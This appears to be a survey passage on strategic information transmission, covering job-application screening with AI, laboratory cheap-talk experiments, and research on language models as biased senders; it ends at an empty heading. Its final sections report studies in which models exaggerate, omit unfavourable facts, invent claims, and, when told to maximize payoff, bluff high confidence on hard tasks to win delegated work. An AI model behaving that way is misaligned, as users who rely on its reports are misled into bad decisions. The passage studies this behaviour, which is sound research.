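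Ball proves more generally that decisions are at least as accurate when the scorer commits as when no one does, and at least as accurate when the receiver commits as when the scorer does. He considers only linear formulas and assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. An employer that relied on this kind of score would also have to avoid reading the applications itself. If it read them after seeing the score, it would be tempted to give them more weight. Candidates would expect this, and the benefit of the formula would disappear.

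### Screening applicants who use AI

Frankel, Kartik and Ball restrict the receiver or scorer to linear rules. An employer could instead set a minimum standard for reports, hire at random among the applicants who meet it, or offer applicants a choice of routes. Qian and Yu ask whether any such rule can keep application materials useful when applicants differ greatly in how well they can use AI to improve those materials.

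In their model, an employer fills a fixed share of positions. It sees each applicant's credentials but not her other qualities, summarized by a number x. She submits a report r about x, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Being hired raises her utility by 1. Reporting more than x lowers it by c((r − x)/γ), where γ is her ability to manipulate reports and c rises at an increasing rate. Reporting x or less has no such effect. The employer announces its hiring rule in advance and sticks to it.

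Suppose two applicants have the same credentials, but one is better by an amount D and the other's ability to manipulate reports is greater by an amount G. Qian and Yu prove that, under any rule, the better applicant's chance of being hired can exceed the other's by at most c(D/G). If c(u) = u², D is 1 and G is 10, the advantage is at most one percentage point, because any report that the better applicant finds worth producing is almost as attractive to the other applicant.

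As manipulation ability varies more widely among applicants, most pairs of applicants differ far more in that ability than in quality. The benefit of using reports shrinks towards zero, and the best rule approaches hiring on credentials alone. Qian and Yu call this strategic feature collapse. It results from the spread in ability and not from the general level, as in the simpler model. Suppose manipulation ability ranges from 1 to 2. If a new tool raises everyone's ability by 100, the employer can respond by demanding stronger reports, and the argument for collapse doesn't apply. If instead the range becomes 1 to 101, reports lose most of their value.

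Before the collapse is complete, the employer can still benefit somewhat from reports by using a two-track rule. It hires applicants with strong credentials without asking for a report. Some of those it would otherwise reject can qualify by meeting a very demanding standard. This works when there is a limit to how well anyone with given credentials can manipulate. The employer sets the standard just out of reach of lower-quality applicants with the greatest ability to manipulate, so the few applicants hired this way are good.

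When the spread is large, this rule does almost as well as the best possible rule, but even the best rule gains little from reports. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hiring on credentials alone produces a value of 1.375 per applicant, and reports add about 0.0098 divided by the spread. With a spread of 10, they add less than 0.1 per cent. The example supports keeping a second way for people with weak credentials to be hired, but it doesn't support asking everyone for a cover letter.

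Applicants may also put a lot of effort into meeting requirements that don't affect who is hired. An employer that cares only about whom it hires is indifferent between two rules that select the same people, even if one requires weeks of preparation and the other none. Qian and Yu construct a case in which successful applicants spend nearly the whole value of the job on meeting a requirement that the employer could drop without changing whom it hires.

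The main weakness of this analysis is its assumption that, among people with the same credentials, manipulation ability is unrelated to quality. Qian and Yu defend it with the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. But they also cite evidence that AI helps weaker writers and lower-quality applicants most, which would violate the assumption. Measuring how much value cover letters have lost requires looking at the hiring data.

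### The price of polish

The analysis so far has taken the cost of gaming as given. When applicants use a commercial AI service, the provider sets part of that cost. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies providers who set a membership fee and a usage charge, knowing that their customers want to look more able than they are.

Applicants in this model have either high or low ability. They can show it through a piece of written work, which AI can help them produce, and through evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. The employer sees the results but not who used AI. Without AI, weaker applicants need more effort than stronger ones to produce good work, which is why good work is informative about ability.

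AI saves the weaker applicant more effort, so she starts using it at a lower standard of work. Over some range, improving the letter further then takes her less effort than it takes a stronger applicant who still writes unaided, so a slightly better letter isn't proof of ability. To stand out, the stronger applicant must write a much better one. If the effort outweighs the value of being recognized, both groups can end up submitting the same letter and the same trial, and the employer can't use them to tell the groups apart.

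A provider with no competitors may prefer this outcome. In one of Vaccari's examples, 80% of applicants have high ability, and being recognized as able rather than weak is worth 1. The provider charges a membership fee of about 0.35 and nothing for use, even though use costs it money. Weaker applicants subscribe, stronger ones write the same letter themselves, and the employer still believes each applicant has an 80% chance of being able. With different fees, the provider could sell to the stronger applicants, and the letters would reveal ability. A score calibrated on letters written under one price plan could therefore become useless under another, even if the software and the applicants' abilities stayed the same.

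Vaccari finds that when two or more providers already offer the same tool, there is an equilibrium in which they charge only what the computing costs and applicants' work fully reveals their ability. This may not happen if providers must first pay to develop the tool, because a second provider that expects competition to eliminate its profits has no reason to enter. The first provider can then keep its monopoly.

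Applicants and providers can spend more on accurate information than it is worth. In another example, one of two competing providers improves its tool for both stronger and weaker applicants. This makes it cheaper for weaker applicants to imitate stronger ones, who must raise the quality of their work from 0.458 to 0.535 to remain distinguishable. The average cost of producing letters and trials rises from 0.264 to 0.273, and the provider spends another 0.016 on the improvement. The employer could already identify ability from the work, so the total extra cost of about 0.025 per applicant gives it no new information. The provider still profits because stronger applicants now buy more assistance.

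These results depend on Vaccari's rule for choosing among equilibria, which whenever possible selects the one where both groups submit the same work. They show what providers' incentives could lead to, but not whether any existing service sets its prices this way.

An employer might respond by making the work trial longer. A modest extension can backfire, because the provider may introduce a new tool and new prices and start selling to weaker applicants, who use the tool to blend in, instead of stronger ones, whose letters reveal their ability. A long enough trial avoids this problem. Once a weaker applicant would have to spend more on imitating a strong performance than recognition is worth to her, the trial alone tells the two groups apart, and the employer no longer needs the letter.

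## Laboratory experiments with people

The models described so far assume that people can work out how incentives affect what a message means. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories, where they can set the sender's bias and record the true state, which is hard to do elsewhere.

### Building a code from nothing

Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental evidence on the evolution of the meaning of messages*, tested whether people could give meaning to messages that had none at first. In their simplest game, six senders and six receivers played 20 rounds in random pairs. The sender saw which of two equally likely states had occurred and sent "A" or "B". The receiver then chose between two actions. If the action suited the state, each player had a 70% chance of winning a dollar. Otherwise neither won anything. All players could see which messages senders had used for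 each state in earlier rounds.

The letter "A" might suggest the first state or the first action, but the first action was wrong in the first state, so the letters didn't provide an obvious code. In the first round, 48% of pairs succeeded, about the rate expected from guessing. The figure rose to 74% by round 10 and 95% by round 20, when 11 of the 15 groups had a perfect code. In another version, each participant saw the messages in a private form, so the messages' names couldn't help at all. All three groups that played it still had a perfect code by the end.

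In their survey, which is the source of these figures, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) report that people did much worse without the shared record of past messages. Playing more rounds partly made up for this, and pairs without the record succeeded about 80% of the time by the end of a 60-round experiment. But with three states and three signals, as in the story of Paul Revere's lanterns, only three groups in ten developed a complete code.

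These groups were not in any equilibrium for many rounds. By round 10, the receiver could already learn something about the state from "A", but less than at round 20. A posterior calculated from the early rounds would have understated how informative "A" was at the end.

People who share a language also develop private codes. The survey describes an experiment by Weber and Camerer in which pairs of participants had to identify photographs of offices as quickly as possible. One pair began by describing the people, computers and charts in a picture, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Another pair named a picture after a professor who looked like someone in it. When the researchers merged the pairs into larger groups, the newcomers didn't know these names, and the merged groups never became as fast as the original pairs.

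### When words start with a meaning

Blume, DeJong and colleagues, in *Evolution of communication with partial common interest* (2001), compared meaningless messages with numbers that stood for recommended actions. Participants first played 20 rounds in which both sides wanted the same thing, then 40 rounds in which their interests partly conflicted. They communicated with both kinds of message, but more clearly when the messages started with a meaning.

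In the game with the sharpest conflict, senders in the second of three states wanted receivers to think they were in the first. In equilibrium, they would imitate senders in the first state so often that those senders could never get their favourite action. Yet in the last five rounds of the version with meaningful messages, senders in the first state always got it. Many senders in the second state did imitate them, but others revealed their state by asking for the action they liked best. Some receivers also kept following recommendations that revealed a state in which another action would have paid them more, a stable pattern the researchers called "sucker behavior".

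### Direct tests of Crawford and Sobel

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran the first direct test of the 1982 model. They used four states and four actions, and in each session four senders and four receivers played 12 rounds. As the bias increased, messages became less informative and receivers matched the state less often, although the effect on matching was weak between neighbouring levels of bias. The design made it hard to tell which equilibrium people were playing. For example, receivers who expected babbling would have been equally happy with action 2 or 3. If they chose 2 after the message "2" and 3 after "3", they would have seemed to believe the sender.

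Cai and Wang (2003, published in 2006) designed a sharper test in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the state, and the sender earned most if the receiver's number exceeded the state by the bias. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. No two people met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

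With a bias of 0.5, the sender can reveal everything in equilibrium. With 1.2 she can separate only the two lowest states from the rest, with 2 only the lowest state, and with 4 nothing. Cai and Wang measured information by correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The predictions below come from the most informative equilibrium:

| Bias | State and message, predicted | State and message, actual | State and action, predicted | State and action, actual |
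|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As predicted, senders' messages revealed less when the bias was larger. But at every bias above 0.5, they revealed more than the theory allows. Receivers also relied on the messages too much. At a bias of 4 they should have ignored them, yet the correlation between message and action was 0.54. Economists call this combination overcommunication, and many later experiments have found it too.

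Receivers didn't profit from the extra information. At a bias of 4, they earned 65.8 points a round on average, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by choosing 5 every time. Senders earned 36.9, compared with 29.5 in the babbling equilibrium. The average across both roles was almost exactly what the theory predicted, so it doesn't show the transfer from receivers to senders.

Receivers went wrong by taking the message "5" too literally, though it did carry some information. When senders sent it at a bias of 4, the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%, and it averaged 3.25. A receiver who chose 5 in response would have earned about 70 points on average, while one who chose 3 would have earned about 80.

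Buyers made a similar mistake in a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, which Blume, Lai and Lim also describe. Sellers knew the quality of an asset and could make unverifiable claims about it. In theory, their interests were so opposed to the buyers' that talk should have had no effect and trade should have collapsed. Instead, buyers believed exaggerated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth. The additional trades increased the combined gains of buyers and sellers, but at the buyers' expense.

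### Why people reveal and believe too much

One explanation is that people dislike lying, as in the models with lying costs. Another is that they reason only a few steps ahead. In the version Cai and Wang used, the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes her. A sender one step up expects to be believed, so she names the action she wants. A receiver one step up expects this and corrects for the bias. At a bias of 4, a truthful sender says "5" when the state is 5, while a sender who expects to be believed says "5" when the state is 1. These were the two most common states when senders said "5".

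Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of their participants to a step on this ladder. Few were on the lowest step. Most senders they classified were one or two steps up, and the most common types of receiver were either two steps up or responding well to how senders actually behaved. The model also accounts for the popularity of the message "9". But the good fit is limited evidence for the model, because Cai and Wang chose truthfulness as the starting point after seeing that the usual one, random behaviour, wouldn't explain the data. Another model, in which people have correct beliefs but make random mistakes, also fitted their data well.

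Eye-tracking evidence is also inconclusive. In a similar game, Wang, Spezio and Camerer found that senders looked too much at the payoffs for the true state, as people who reason only a few steps might. Senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or mental effort.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, asked people for the reasons for their choices. They recruited 240 students in Hong Kong, 160 of whom played in teams of two. Each team member wrote down what they expected the other side to do and what their own team should do, then made a choice. A computer picked one member's choice at random, which gave both members a reason to explain themselves honestly.

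In the main game, the state was blue or green with equal probability. The sender could say "blue", "green" or "either". The payoffs depended on the state and on which of three actions the receiver chose:

| Receiver's action | Sender's payoff if blue | Receiver's payoff if blue | Sender's payoff if green | Receiver's payoff if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
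| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A sender in the blue state wants the receiver to know the state. A sender in the green state wants the receiver to choose the safe action Z, and would rather the receiver believe the state is blue than learn that it is green. In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver always chooses Z and earns 50, but receivers in the experiment earned 57.6.

Given their written beliefs about how receivers would react, senders chose the most profitable message 85% of the time overall and 70% of the time in the green state, where honesty was costly. Only 7% of their stated beliefs matched the equilibrium. Senders cited payoffs in 95% of their written reasons and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in 6%. They behaved much the same whether or not they knew the round would count towards the receiver's pay, which suggests that kindness played little part.

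Participants also took part in a task with no receiver. The computer rolled two dice for each person, who reported the lower number and earned more for a higher report. Sixty per cent reported a six, although the lower of two dice is a six only about 3% of the time. But 28% reported truthfully, which earned them less than claiming a six unless they really had one. These people also avoided false statements more often as senders in the colour game, in 89% of cases compared with 75% among those who had lied about the dice. The two groups differed most clearly in how often they said "either", which is never false.

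In this game, senders' beliefs about receivers mattered much more than any dislike of lying. But senders could say "either", so they rarely had to choose between lying and losing money. This makes the game a weak test of how much people will give up to avoid a lie.

Experience doesn't reliably remove the problem. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds, and the excessive trust in the 2001 experiment lasted for 40 rounds. In another experiment in the survey, two senders advised one receiver. Exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down.

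Experiments often find overcommunication, but this depends on the game, and people can also communicate less than expected. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, studied a game in which the sender's and receiver's interests sometimes conflicted and sometimes agreed. Some senders deceived receivers even when their interests agreed, and there was more miscommunication than in earlier experiments.

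### Free text and vague words

Most of these experiments limited senders to a few numbers or labels. This might cause overcommunication, because someone who has to name an exact number can't easily say "somewhere in the upper half". Minozzi and Woon (2024) tested this with 74 participants in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100. Some senders chose a number on a slider, while others typed whatever they liked. Each group played 15 rounds with a bias of 80 and then 15 with a bias of 40. On the 0 to 1 scale used earlier, these biases are 0.40 and 0.20, so talk should convey nothing in the first half and very little in the second.

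Free text moved behaviour further from the theory, contrary to what Minozzi and Woon expected. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Receivers missed the state by 39.0 on average with text and by 43.6 with numbers. The average miss in the most informative equilibrium would have been about 45.5, so receivers did better than the theoretical best with both kinds of message, and by much more with text.

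The benefit went mainly to senders. At the higher bias they earned about $1.16 more per round with text, while receivers' earnings hardly changed. There were only six sessions, so the size of these effects is uncertain. People always played the higher bias first, so some of the improvement at the lower bias may have come from practice.

Free text also lets senders be vague. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) studied when people choose vague language. In their first study, 500 senders told 500 receivers the chance that a ball drawn from a box was red. About half of the senders wrote one message with a number and another with a word, such as "probable", and said which they would rather send. Depending on the round, a sender earned more if the receiver's estimate was accurate, high or low.

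Senders preferred the word 14% of the time when accuracy paid, 35% when a high estimate paid, and 40% when a low estimate paid. Vagueness seems to be a large part of the word's appeal, because the other senders, who chose between an exact number and a ten-point range, reacted to the incentives in much the same way. A sender who knows that the chance is 57% would be lying if she said "60%", but not if she said "between 55 and 65%".

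To compare words with numbers, Thaler and colleagues asked participants what number they thought others would attach to each word. By this measure, about half of the senders' word messages differed from the truth by more than three percentage points in the profitable direction, compared with about a quarter of their numbers. Most senders therefore kept their numbers close to the truth even when exaggerating would have earned them more. A sender who cared only about money and expected to be believed would have exaggerated, so this is better evidence of lying aversion than any result from the colour game. It also shows how easily people get around that aversion when they can use a less exact word.

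Receivers' estimates were 22.7 percentage points higher when the sender wanted a high estimate than when she wanted a low one. The numbers senders gave differed by about as much, so receivers seem to have corrected little for the senders' slant. Even the half of receivers who knew what their sender stood to gain didn't correct enough.

In the second study, academic researchers told government policymakers how large an effect a research paper had found. Of the researchers with an incentive to make the effect sound large, 42% described it in words, compared with 13% of those with an incentive to be accurate. Policymakers who heard from the first group gave estimates that were 22% higher. The incentive evidently affected both researchers and policymakers despite their experience with evidence.

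### Trusting silence

In the colour game, the message "either" is always true, so its literal meaning gives no information about the state. But senders rarely used it in the blue state, and the state was green 92% of the times they sent it. A receiver who understood this would have chosen Y and earned about 74 points on average. Receivers most often chose the safe action Z, which earned 50 points and was what senders in the green state wanted.

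Receivers make a similar mistake when a sender withholds evidence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which senders could disclose or withhold information but couldn't falsify it. According to the unravelling argument, receivers should assume the worst about silence, and senders should then disclose everything except the worst news. Instead, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so withholding bad news was a sensible response to receivers who were too trusting.

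In the earlier hiring example, the unravelling can stop if the employer trusts silent candidates too much. The employer judges a candidate who shows one "high" out of three tests to be good with probability 0.18. If the employer gives silent candidates a 0.25 probability of being good, that candidate does better to send nothing. The unravelling would resume if the employer learned that the true probability for silent candidates was only 0.12.

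### Small stakes and real decisions

These experiments involved little money. In Minozzi and Woon's game, missing the state by another 20 points cost a receiver one dollar, and only if the computer picked that round for payment. In the first study by Thaler and colleagues, ten of the 500 senders could win a bonus of up to $50, an average of at most a dollar per sender. A job is worth far more, so an applicant has a much stronger reason to exaggerate. But a bad hire is costly, so an employer has more reason to be careful. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

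Most of these experiments also gave the sender a limited bias, like the manager who wants somewhat more capacity than headquarters does. The senders in the ball experiment who earned more from a higher estimate were more like job applicants, but they sent only one short message to a stranger and faced no references, interviews or risk of dismissal for a false claim. So the share of honest senders in such a game is a poor guide to the share of honest applicants.

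The evidence about receivers is easier to apply. Receivers believed senders too much, even though the researchers explained the rules, told them how likely each state was and, in some versions, showed them exactly what the sender stood to gain. Employers usually know less about applicants' incentives, although some have years of practice that a student in a two-hour session lacks.

Cai and Wang's receivers saw the true state after every round, whatever they had chosen. An employer finds out how good its hires are but seldom how good the people it turned away were, so practice may not teach it much about its mistakes.

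## AI systems as senders

A language model can also be the sender. A shopping assistant may earn its owner more when customers buy more, and a coding assistant may earn its owner more when customers give it more work, so either can have a bias much like the regional manager's. But a fixed version of a model also resembles a blood test, because someone with access to it can run it thousands of times on cases with known answers and record how often each message appears in each state. That record gives P(m | θ), which a receiver can combine with prior beliefs using Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each state is after a given message. The record stays correct only while the model keeps reporting in the same way, and a new instruction about its goals or further training on customers' reactions could change that.

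### Language models in Crawford and Sobel's game

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as senders in the standard case of Crawford and Sobel's model. Each model received the state (a random number between 0 and 1), both players' payoffs and its own bias, then wrote one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. One version of the instructions was neutral, one told the model to maximize its payoff, and one stressed honesty. Every model got the same 200 states under each combination of bias and instructions. With later additions, the study collected 39,569 messages.

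The original plan covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The averages leave out Llama because 16% of its messages broke the required format. Newer models exist and may behave differently.

No receiver took part. The researchers instead estimated what a well-informed receiver would conclude from each message. Most messages were plain numbers, so they fitted a line that predicted the state from the number, and applied it only to messages they hadn't used to fit it. They then measured informativeness on a scale from 0, where the messages convey nothing, to 1, where they reveal which of 20 equal bands contains the state:

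| Bias | Intervals in the best equilibrium | Informativeness of that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full revelation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Like the people in laboratory experiments, the models revealed less as the bias rose but always more than the theory allows. Whether the instructions stressed payoffs or honesty made almost no difference.

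The models mostly reported the state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.60, the typical message was "0.72". In Cai and Wang's experiment, senders who expected to be believed did the same. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract 0.12 and recover the state exactly, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing.

A naive receiver would choose 0.72, for a loss of 0.12², or 0.0144. A rational receiver loses 0.0352 in the best equilibrium, more than twice as much, so taking these models at face value would have worked better than playing the equilibrium. But "0.72" means 0.72 from a model with no bias and 0.60 from one with a bias of 0.12, and nothing in the message shows which. Only someone who knows the model's instructions can correct for the bias.

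The researchers also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium if asked. They told each model how many intervals the best equilibrium has, but not where the cut-offs lie. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 27 to 64% and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 45%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never named a correct interval.

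The reasoning models may have recalled the equilibrium rather than worked it out, because the formula for the cut-offs is standard and probably appears in their training data. As a check, the researchers gave the models a false number of intervals, two more than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 tended to accept the false number, so it may have succeeded earlier only because it can construct a partition of whatever size it is given.

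No model adopted the equilibrium without the hint, but this isn't good evidence of honesty, because the equilibrium would have left the model worse off. The estimated receiver learns a model's reporting habit and then treats it as fixed, so the model is in the same position as a manager who can commit to telling the whole truth. With a bias of 0.12, its expected loss is 0.0144 from full revelation and 0.0496 in the best equilibrium. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what these models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

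The researchers' first attempt to decode the messages failed. After the hint, GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote "Interval 7" and sometimes gave the interval's endpoints, but the planned software took the first number in each message and put them all on one scale. At a bias of 0.01, this made GPT-5.5 appear to separate the states into only two groups, although 80% of the messages named one of the seven equilibrium intervals exactly. The researchers found the error only by rereading the raw text. An automated receiver could make the same mistake with nobody checking it.

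Models may also react to messages that people can't easily interpret. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) found that models in cooperation games responded to numbers they sent each other, even though the numbers had no assigned meaning. The effect on cooperation differed from model to model.

### An algorithm that learns from reactions

The language models that played Crawford and Sobel's game never saw how a receiver responded. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that learns only from responses, as a rental platform might if it adjusted its price suggestions based on how hosts responded to them.

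The sender is a simple reinforcement learner, a program that learns to favour messages that have led to high payoffs. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and message, which is an estimate of the payoff from sending that message in that state. After each round it moves the relevant entry towards the payoff it has just received. It usually sends the message with the highest entry for the current state, but sometimes it picks one at random. The receiver is fully rational and always knows how likely the sender is to send each message in each state.

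When the two sides want the same thing, the algorithm can develop a language from messages that start with no meaning. Suppose it begins by sending every message equally often in every state, so the receiver ignores them all. By chance, it then sends one message slightly more often when the state is 0.2. The receiver's response to that message moves slightly towards 0.2, so sending it now earns a higher reward in that state and a lower one in distant states. The algorithm then sends it more often in that state and less often in distant ones, which makes its meaning clearer. Calvano and colleagues prove that, with 21 possible states, any outcome the algorithm settles on provides at least 98% of the benefit of full information.

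If the sender's bias is more than half the gap between neighbouring states, the algorithm never settles on an equilibrium, and in simulations its language keeps changing. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the states are 0.05 apart. In state 0.20 the best action for the sender is 0.30, so the algorithm learns to send the message that has so far meant 0.30. If it sends that message equally often in states 0.20 and 0.30, the message comes to mean 0.25. Meanwhile, in state 0.30 the algorithm has been learning to send a message that means a higher state.

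As this continues, the algorithm stops sending the old message in the lowest states. It now sends that message only when experimenting at random, so the receiver treats it as uninformative and responds with about 0.5. That response suits a sender in a state a little below the middle, so the algorithm starts using the message there, and the cycle goes on. The highest states are the only ones for which it keeps sending a single shared message.

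In every simulation with a bias, both the sender and the receiver did better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model. The algorithm can always gain by switching messages in some state, unlike a sender in equilibrium, but it learns this only gradually. Until it does, it uses different messages in different states, and the receiver can tell the states apart because she always knows the current code.

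Real receivers rarely know that much. They would have to learn the code from past messages, and what they learned last month could be wrong now even if the messages are as informative as ever. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication would be less informative if the receiver learned more slowly than the algorithm, and might even collapse into babbling. One variation is more encouraging for human readers. When they added a small penalty for departing from a natural wording, or some receivers who took messages literally, the algorithm tended to adopt the natural wording.

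### When the receiver can check some claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game in which the receiver can check only part of what the sender claims. The sender is a language model representing a job applicant, an insurance claimant or someone selling a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts about the case, half of which the receiver could check, and chooses which to mention. Each claim slightly reduces its payoff, and it faces a penalty if a check exposes a lie. The receiver, another language model, can make only a few checks and must then estimate all the facts, including those the sender left out. The five models in the tournament were GPT-5-mini, Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and GPT-4.1-mini.

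Mahmud and colleagues tested how checking affects behaviour by changing the rules for one pair, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. In a cheap-talk version, where claims carried no penalty and the receiver could check none of them, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. In a disclosure version, the receiver saw the truth about every fact that Grok mentioned. Grok mostly stopped inventing facts, but left out more and mentioned only favourable ones. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in the disclosure version and least accurate in the cheap-talk version.

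These results come from a single pair of models. The cheap-talk version also removed both the checks on claims and the cost of making them, so the lower cost may explain some of the change. The direction of the change still fits the earlier theory of disclosure.

According to that theory, the receiver should treat silence as a bad sign, but some of the models didn't. In the tournament games with 24 facts, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini as receivers assumed, on average, that the omitted facts were about as good as usual. This could be partly justified, since each claim costs money and a sender may stay silent to save it. As in Dye's model, silence is harder to interpret when the sender may have an innocent reason for it.

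As a sender, GPT-4.1-mini scored zero for both invention and exaggeration, but it left out facts that carried more than half of the total weight in its payoff. An auditor who checked only its statements would miss these omissions.

### Claiming confidence to win work

Many AI systems can report how likely they are to get a task right. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models what happens when those reports determine whether the system is given the task.

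A user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself with an effort of 0.50, or delegate it to the system for a fee of 0.10, which the system collects even if it fails. She should therefore delegate if the chance of success is above 60%. The system has an 85% chance of success if the task is easy for it and a 15% chance if the task is hard. It knows which kind of task it faces and reports either high or low confidence. Some systems are honest, and the rest are strategic and aim only to collect fees. The user doesn't know which kind of system she has, or how often its tasks are easy. The game lasts two rounds, and she sees whether the system succeeds only if she delegates.

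In the second round, a strategic system has no reputation left to protect, so it reports high confidence whenever that will get it the work. Suppose half of all systems are honest and half of all tasks are easy. Out of every 100 tasks, the user will get high reports on all 50 easy ones and 25 of the hard ones. About 46 of those 75 tasks would succeed, so a high report indicates a 62% chance of success, rather than the 85% it would indicate if every system were honest. That is barely enough for the user to delegate. If the share of honest systems falls to 30%, the chance drops to 56%, and she does every task herself, including the 50 easy ones that the system would probably have got right.

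Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic systems isn't an equilibrium in the first round either, whenever the reports affect payoffs. If the user believed that every high report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A system could then bluff without damaging its reputation. In equilibrium, a failure makes her more suspicious. If the system would lose her trust after one failure, it bluffs on every hard task only if it values the first fee more than 0.85 times as much as the second, because a bluff fails with probability 0.85. Otherwise it bluffs on some hard tasks.

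A strategic system may also hide its confidence by sending a low report, but only if the user regards a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest systems always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic systems can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they are in the majority.

The researchers then gave the system's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI. They told it the true chance of success for each task, so poor self-knowledge could not explain any misreporting. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. If all systems behaved this way and half of all tasks were easy, tasks reported with high confidence would succeed just under 60% of the time, slightly too rarely to justify delegating.

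The prompt described the model as strategic, stated that its reports didn't have to be true, and instructed it to maximize its payoff. The experiment therefore shows what a model may do when its operator gives it such a goal, not what it does by default. The model also bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it bluffed on 72% of hard tasks, apparently because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. In cases where she was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average.

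According to Arghal and colleagues, a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest system. If she understood the system's strategy, she would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need to recover the rest.

The main assumption behind these results is that the system earns the same whether it succeeds or fails. If it instead earned 0.10 for each success and paid the user 0.10 for each failure, it would gain 0.07 on average from an easy task and lose 0.07 on average from a hard one. The user would still want to delegate only the easy tasks, so in a single round a strategic system would have no reason to lie.

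### Competing for a rater's approval

Companies also train chatbots by showing people two answers to the same question and rewarding the one they prefer. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) ask whether this encourages truthful answers. In their model, one system has the documents or tools it needs to find the right answer, while the other lacks this information and makes up something plausible. Each system's only goal is to be chosen by the rater. She uses her own imperfect knowledge to try to identify the informed system.

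Suppose the right answer is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the rater's own estimate can be off by up to 0.5. She can rule out any answer more than 0.5 from her estimate. The true answer always passes this check, while a made-up answer of 0 passes half the time and a made-up answer of 1 passes only a quarter of the time. If the rater tossed a coin whenever both the true and made-up answers passed, the uninformed system would do best with an answer near the middle.

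In the best equilibrium for the rater, she tends to favour the more extreme answer when both survive the check. She picks the uninformed system 42% of the time when it answers 0 and survives, and 83% of the time when it answers 1 and survives. Its overall chance of winning is about 21% either way, so it gains nothing by giving the safer answer. Its made-up answers have exactly the same distribution as true ones, so nobody could identify it by counting how often it gives each answer.

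The informed system does best by telling the truth. The rater picks it 79% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that she couldn't do better by questioning the two systems in any other way, even if she could commit to a rule in advance. If her own estimate were less accurate, off by up to 1, she would pick the informed system only 67% of the time.

Truthful answers here depend on how the rater breaks ties, and she could break them differently. When both answers pass her check, each is equally likely to be true, so she has no reason to favour or avoid the extreme one. Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence from Sharma and colleagues that people give higher ratings to answers that match their existing beliefs. Raters like that would push an uninformed system towards safe answers.

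The model also assumes that exactly one of the two systems is informed, and that both systems know which one. Truthful reporting still occurs when the informed system is only partly informed, as long as the other knows less. But the uninformed system may then favour moderate answers, as it may when the rater already trusts it more than its rival.

### When old calibration data still apply

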